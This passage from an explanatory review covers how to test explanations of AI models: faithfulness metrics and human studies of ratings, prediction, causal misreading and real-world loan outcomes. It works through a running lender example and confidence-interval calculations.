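Measuring confidence was also essential. When the filler-tokens metric was scored only by whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity for Qwen fell to between 0.44 and 0.50. This weakens Zaman and Srivastava's later defence of silent chains of thought, because that defence used a yes-or-no version of the metric. Their version used a single set of dots instead of one for each character, so the results may not carry over exactly. The unlearning test does not have this problem.

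The benchmark also depends on whether the edits work. If they do, an edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half the analogy pairs, perhaps because the analogy edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.32 and 0.94, are therefore hard to interpret. Most of the explanations were also written to fit the edits, not generated by the edited models. Scores were generally lower with model-generated explanations, but the differences were not statistically significant.

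*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness metrics to select which of a model's explanations to include as examples in its prompts. The metrics could disagree substantially, so the choice of metric affected both which explanations went into the prompts and how much they improved the model's answers.

Causal Diagnosticity cannot assess the hint test, because the benchmark supplies explanations in advance, while the hint test requires the model to write a new one after each change. A lender can roughly check its test by planting the cause of the decisions. It could instruct one copy of Model F to refuse anyone without a job and another to refuse anyone without savings, then run the test on both copies with the same letters. Changing the job should affect only the first copy's decisions, and changing savings should affect only the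 second's. If the test cannot detect even this difference, the lender should not trust it to detect causes that nobody planted.

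## Testing whether an explanation helps people

The lender could send the rejected applicant Model D's exact formula, 0.05 × income − 0.1 × debt, but he might not be able to use it to predict another decision or get a loan. The only way to find out is to test the explanation on people.

Dembinsky and colleagues describe three levels of evaluation, in rising order of effort and cost: automatic tests, experiments in which laypeople do simplified tasks, and experiments in which a system's real users do real tasks. Tests with people range from questionnaires to trials that follow applicants for a year.

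| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rating satisfaction or trust | People like the explanation | Whether it is true, and whether they learned anything |
| Choosing the better of two models | People can spot a bad reason | Whether they would notice a fault that looks sensible |
| Predicting the model's output | People have learned something about how the model behaves | Whether they can do anything with this knowledge |
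| Doing a real task | People make better decisions | Whether they understood the model or just trusted it more |
| Getting a refusal reversed | Applicants get loans they would otherwise not have got | Whether the explanation would work for another model or other applicants |

### Ratings and choosing between models

People who rate explanations usually don't know how the model works, so their ratings reflect how plausible an explanation sounds. If our first applicant receives two letters, one attributing the decision to her lack of a job and the other to her lack of savings, she can say which sounds more reasonable but not which is true. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust predictions more when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. Ratings are still useful for finding letters that people cannot follow.

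Choosing between models is harder to do by instinct, because there is a right answer. "Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, used this test. Participants saw explanations of two text classifiers and chose which would work better on new texts. Most chose correctly, but a person can do so by noticing a single obviously bad reason, such as reliance on an irrelevant word. The test would be much harder if both models gave plausible reasons, as Models A and B do.

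### Predicting the model's decisions

The prediction test has two versions, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both versions with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods:

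- LIME
- Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the model's output
- a series of edits that leads to a different output
- a comparison with a typical case, called a prototype
- a combination of the other four

On the census data, LIME improved accuracy by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 20. Prototypes improved accuracy on altered inputs by about 10 points, with an interval of 1 to 18. These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one if no explanation had any effect. The prototype method uses its own model, so the students who used it were predicting the outputs of a different model.

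The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". On the film reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, but improved the students' accuracy by only 1 point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A useful relationship is still possible, but these results give a lender no reason to choose explanations by their ratings.

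One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model judged a review of "a bittersweet film" to be positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition. The students then predicted the output for an altered review that called the film "teary" and changed a few other words. The model judged it negative, but only 7 of 13 answers were right after the students had seen explanations from the various methods. Anchor's rule could not help once "bittersweet" was gone, because it gave a word that was sufficient for the positive judgement and the students needed to know which words were necessary.

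### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

People can do well in a prediction test without understanding anything if the explanation contains the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the model's predicted output. Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid this and other problems, and a lender could apply the same rules to Model D:

1. **Test people on different applications from the ones explained.** If an explanation says that the man would have been approved with an income of 44, asking about an income of 44 only tests whether people can read. A better question is what would happen with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. Model D would approve him with a score of 1.2, although neither change would be enough alone.
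2. **Compare with people who see the same examples without explanations.** Otherwise, the study cannot separate what people learned from the explanations from what they learned from the examples.
3. **Balance the test questions.** If Model D refused 80% of the test applicants, someone who always predicted a refusal would be right 80% of the time. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer instead of predicting the model's.
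4. **Require an answer to every question.** If people can skip questions, an explanation that covers only a few cases may look better than it is.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, because the students answered the same questions before and after seeing them. But the students also had more practice by the second round. A group that took the test twice without explanations would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

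### How certain is a gain of eight points?

Suppose that a lender tests its explanations of Model D on two groups, each of which makes 400 predictions. The group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with them gets 68% right. The gain is 8 points, and its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.68 × 0.32/400) = 0.034

The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.4, or about 1 to 15 points, so the explanations might make almost no difference or a considerable one.

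This calculation treats all 400 predictions in a group as independent, which would be reasonable if 400 people had each made one. Suppose instead that 20 people each made 20 predictions. Some people are better at the task than others, so one person's answers tend to resemble one another. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of predictions per person and ρ is the correlation between two predictions by the same person. Even if ρ is only 0.05, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.4, and the interval becomes about −1 to 17. The lender can no longer rule out that the explanations had no effect.

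The test questions are also a sample, so explanations that help with 20 particular applications might not help with others. Hase and Bansal allowed for both problems by repeatedly drawing random samples of their students and questions and recalculating the gain each time. This partly explains why their intervals are so wide, and it is a good reason to recruit more people instead of asking each person more questions.

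### "Because" and "if"

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared two ways of explaining the same decision. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, weight, sex, drinking time and whether the person had eaten.

In the first phase, people made 40 predictions and saw the app's decision after each one. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, for example that John, who drank 4 units, would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3. A second group saw what Warren and colleagues call causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". A control group saw only the decision. In the second phase, everyone made 40 predictions about new people without feedback or explanations, so no explanation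 could reveal the answer.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations, but the effect size calculated from its averages and standard deviations is about 0.57. The difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −1.5 to 6 points, so the study does not show that the two work equally well.

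The groups' opinions differed much more. The counterfactual group scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the causal group on satisfaction and 0.88 higher on trust. Neither group differed significantly on these scores from the control group, which was told only the decision.

The two explanations also differ in content. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3. The counterfactual's small advantage may come from this extra fact and not from the word "if". Neither explanation used a causal model of the people, so both only describe how the app's formula responds to its inputs.

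In later experiments with a similar app, people again rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. Counterfactuals did help when people had to say whether they themselves would drive, although "because" sentences worked better in 6 of the 16 cases. The experimenters also relabelled the same task as a question about the safety of chemicals. On average, people predicted 66% of decisions correctly for alcohol but only 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. Much of their success with the alcohol app may therefore have come from what they already knew about drinking.

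### When a language model explains itself

As the previous section described, language models' explanations helped other language models predict the behavior of the models that wrote them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations also help people. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

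The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Hong and Roth describe the improvement in accuracy as measurable but modest. They evaluated 100 follow-up questions of each of seven types. If that means 700 independent predictions in each phase, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about −3 to 7 percentage points, so accuracy may not have improved.

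The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted GPT-4's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. But a persuasive detail could mislead them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation turning a correct prediction into a wrong one.

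The result also depended on how the researchers produced the follow-up questions. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 points when the researchers added background facts to the original question, but changed it by between −2 and +1 points when language models wrote the follow-up questions.

Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may have come from the models answering more often, because they could decline to make a prediction. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Researchers who use language models in place of people may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps.

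### Taking an explanation as advice

People may also learn something false from a true explanation. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, from taking an advanced degree to renting a penthouse. Some also saw an AI system's prediction that Tom's salary was below £30,000. Others saw this prediction with explanations, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

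The explanation is about the system's prediction, and buying a plant would not raise Tom's salary. Yet people who saw explanations were more willing to recommend such actions than people who saw only the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they expected each factor to go with a high salary. The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not just what they thought would predict one. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers.

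In a second experiment with 271 people, Tešić and Hahn added a note to some of the explanations. It warned that AI systems learn correlations and that the factors they use do not necessarily cause higher salaries. The note reduced people's recommendations to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. Nobody had to spend their own money, so neither experiment shows how often people would act on such a mistake.

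The loan applicant whom Model D refused could make a related mistake. He might read "you would have been approved with an income of 44" as a promise that he will be approved if he finds a better-paid job, even if he has to borrow for a car to take it.

A general warning about correlation would not help the applicant much, because his income does affect Model D's decision. The lender should instead write that the figure applies only if his debt stays at 12. It could test the letter by asking readers whether he would get the loan if he earned 14 more but also borrowed 3 for a car. The correct answer is no, so if most readers say yes, the letter is misleading even though it is accurate.

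### Real tasks and reversed refusals

Better performance on a real task is stronger evidence than accurate predictions, but it can mislead. Suppose loan officers receive a model's recommendations, which are right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, the officers follow 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. They make 64 correct decisions by following the model and 4 by overruling it, for a total of 68.

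Now suppose that explanations persuade the officers to follow 90% of the recommendations, again whether right or wrong. They make 74 correct decisions, 72 by following the model and 2 by overruling it. Their accuracy has risen by 6 percentage points, but they catch half as many of the model's mistakes. A study should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect recommendations. It should also include a group that sees recommendations without explanations, because comparing officers who have both with officers who have neither can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the recommendations.

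For a refused applicant, the most valuable test is whether the explanation helps her get a loan. A lender could randomly send refused applicants either its ordinary letter or one with an explanation, then compare the percentage of each group that gets a loan within a year. The percentages should be based on everyone who was sent each letter, including people who never reapply. Otherwise, an explanation that only discouraged weak applicants from trying again would appear to help.

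Such a trial would be expensive. If 10% of applicants succeeded with the ordinary letter and 15% with the explanation, the lender would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to keep the model unchanged for a year or record every change. Hase and Bansal, Warren and colleagues, and Hong and Roth measured only predictions, so their results do not show whether explanations help anyone overturn a decision.

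### Do explanations change anything in practice?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that explanations rarely influence real work and that people often discard them after producing them. They want researchers to spend less effort inventing methods and more establishing what explanations are for and whether they serve that purpose.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and its classifications matched the researchers' in 22 of 25 checks. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier review with a similar result, in which 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations tested them on users.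 The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where studies with users are more common.

They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen said they had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Only 4 had conducted a user study. When choosing a method, 18 had considered ease of use, but only 10 had considered whether rigorous research supported the method.

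These answers are too weak to support the paper's conclusion. The paper later describes the 13 as people who "could not integrate explanations into workflows", although they had said only that they found it difficult. And 26 of the 34 said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. Both replies are reasonable, but they also mean that the survey cannot show how often explanations change a decision. Measuring that would require recording what people decide with and without explanations.

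They do not think every new method needs a large trial. They suggest checking whether an automatic score predicts how well people do on a particular task, and using the score for that task only if it does. For example, a lender could measure the infidelity of several kinds of explanation and test each kind on a few hundred people. If people did not predict Model D's decisions better when given explanations with lower infidelity, the lender would have no reason to use that score to choose its letters.
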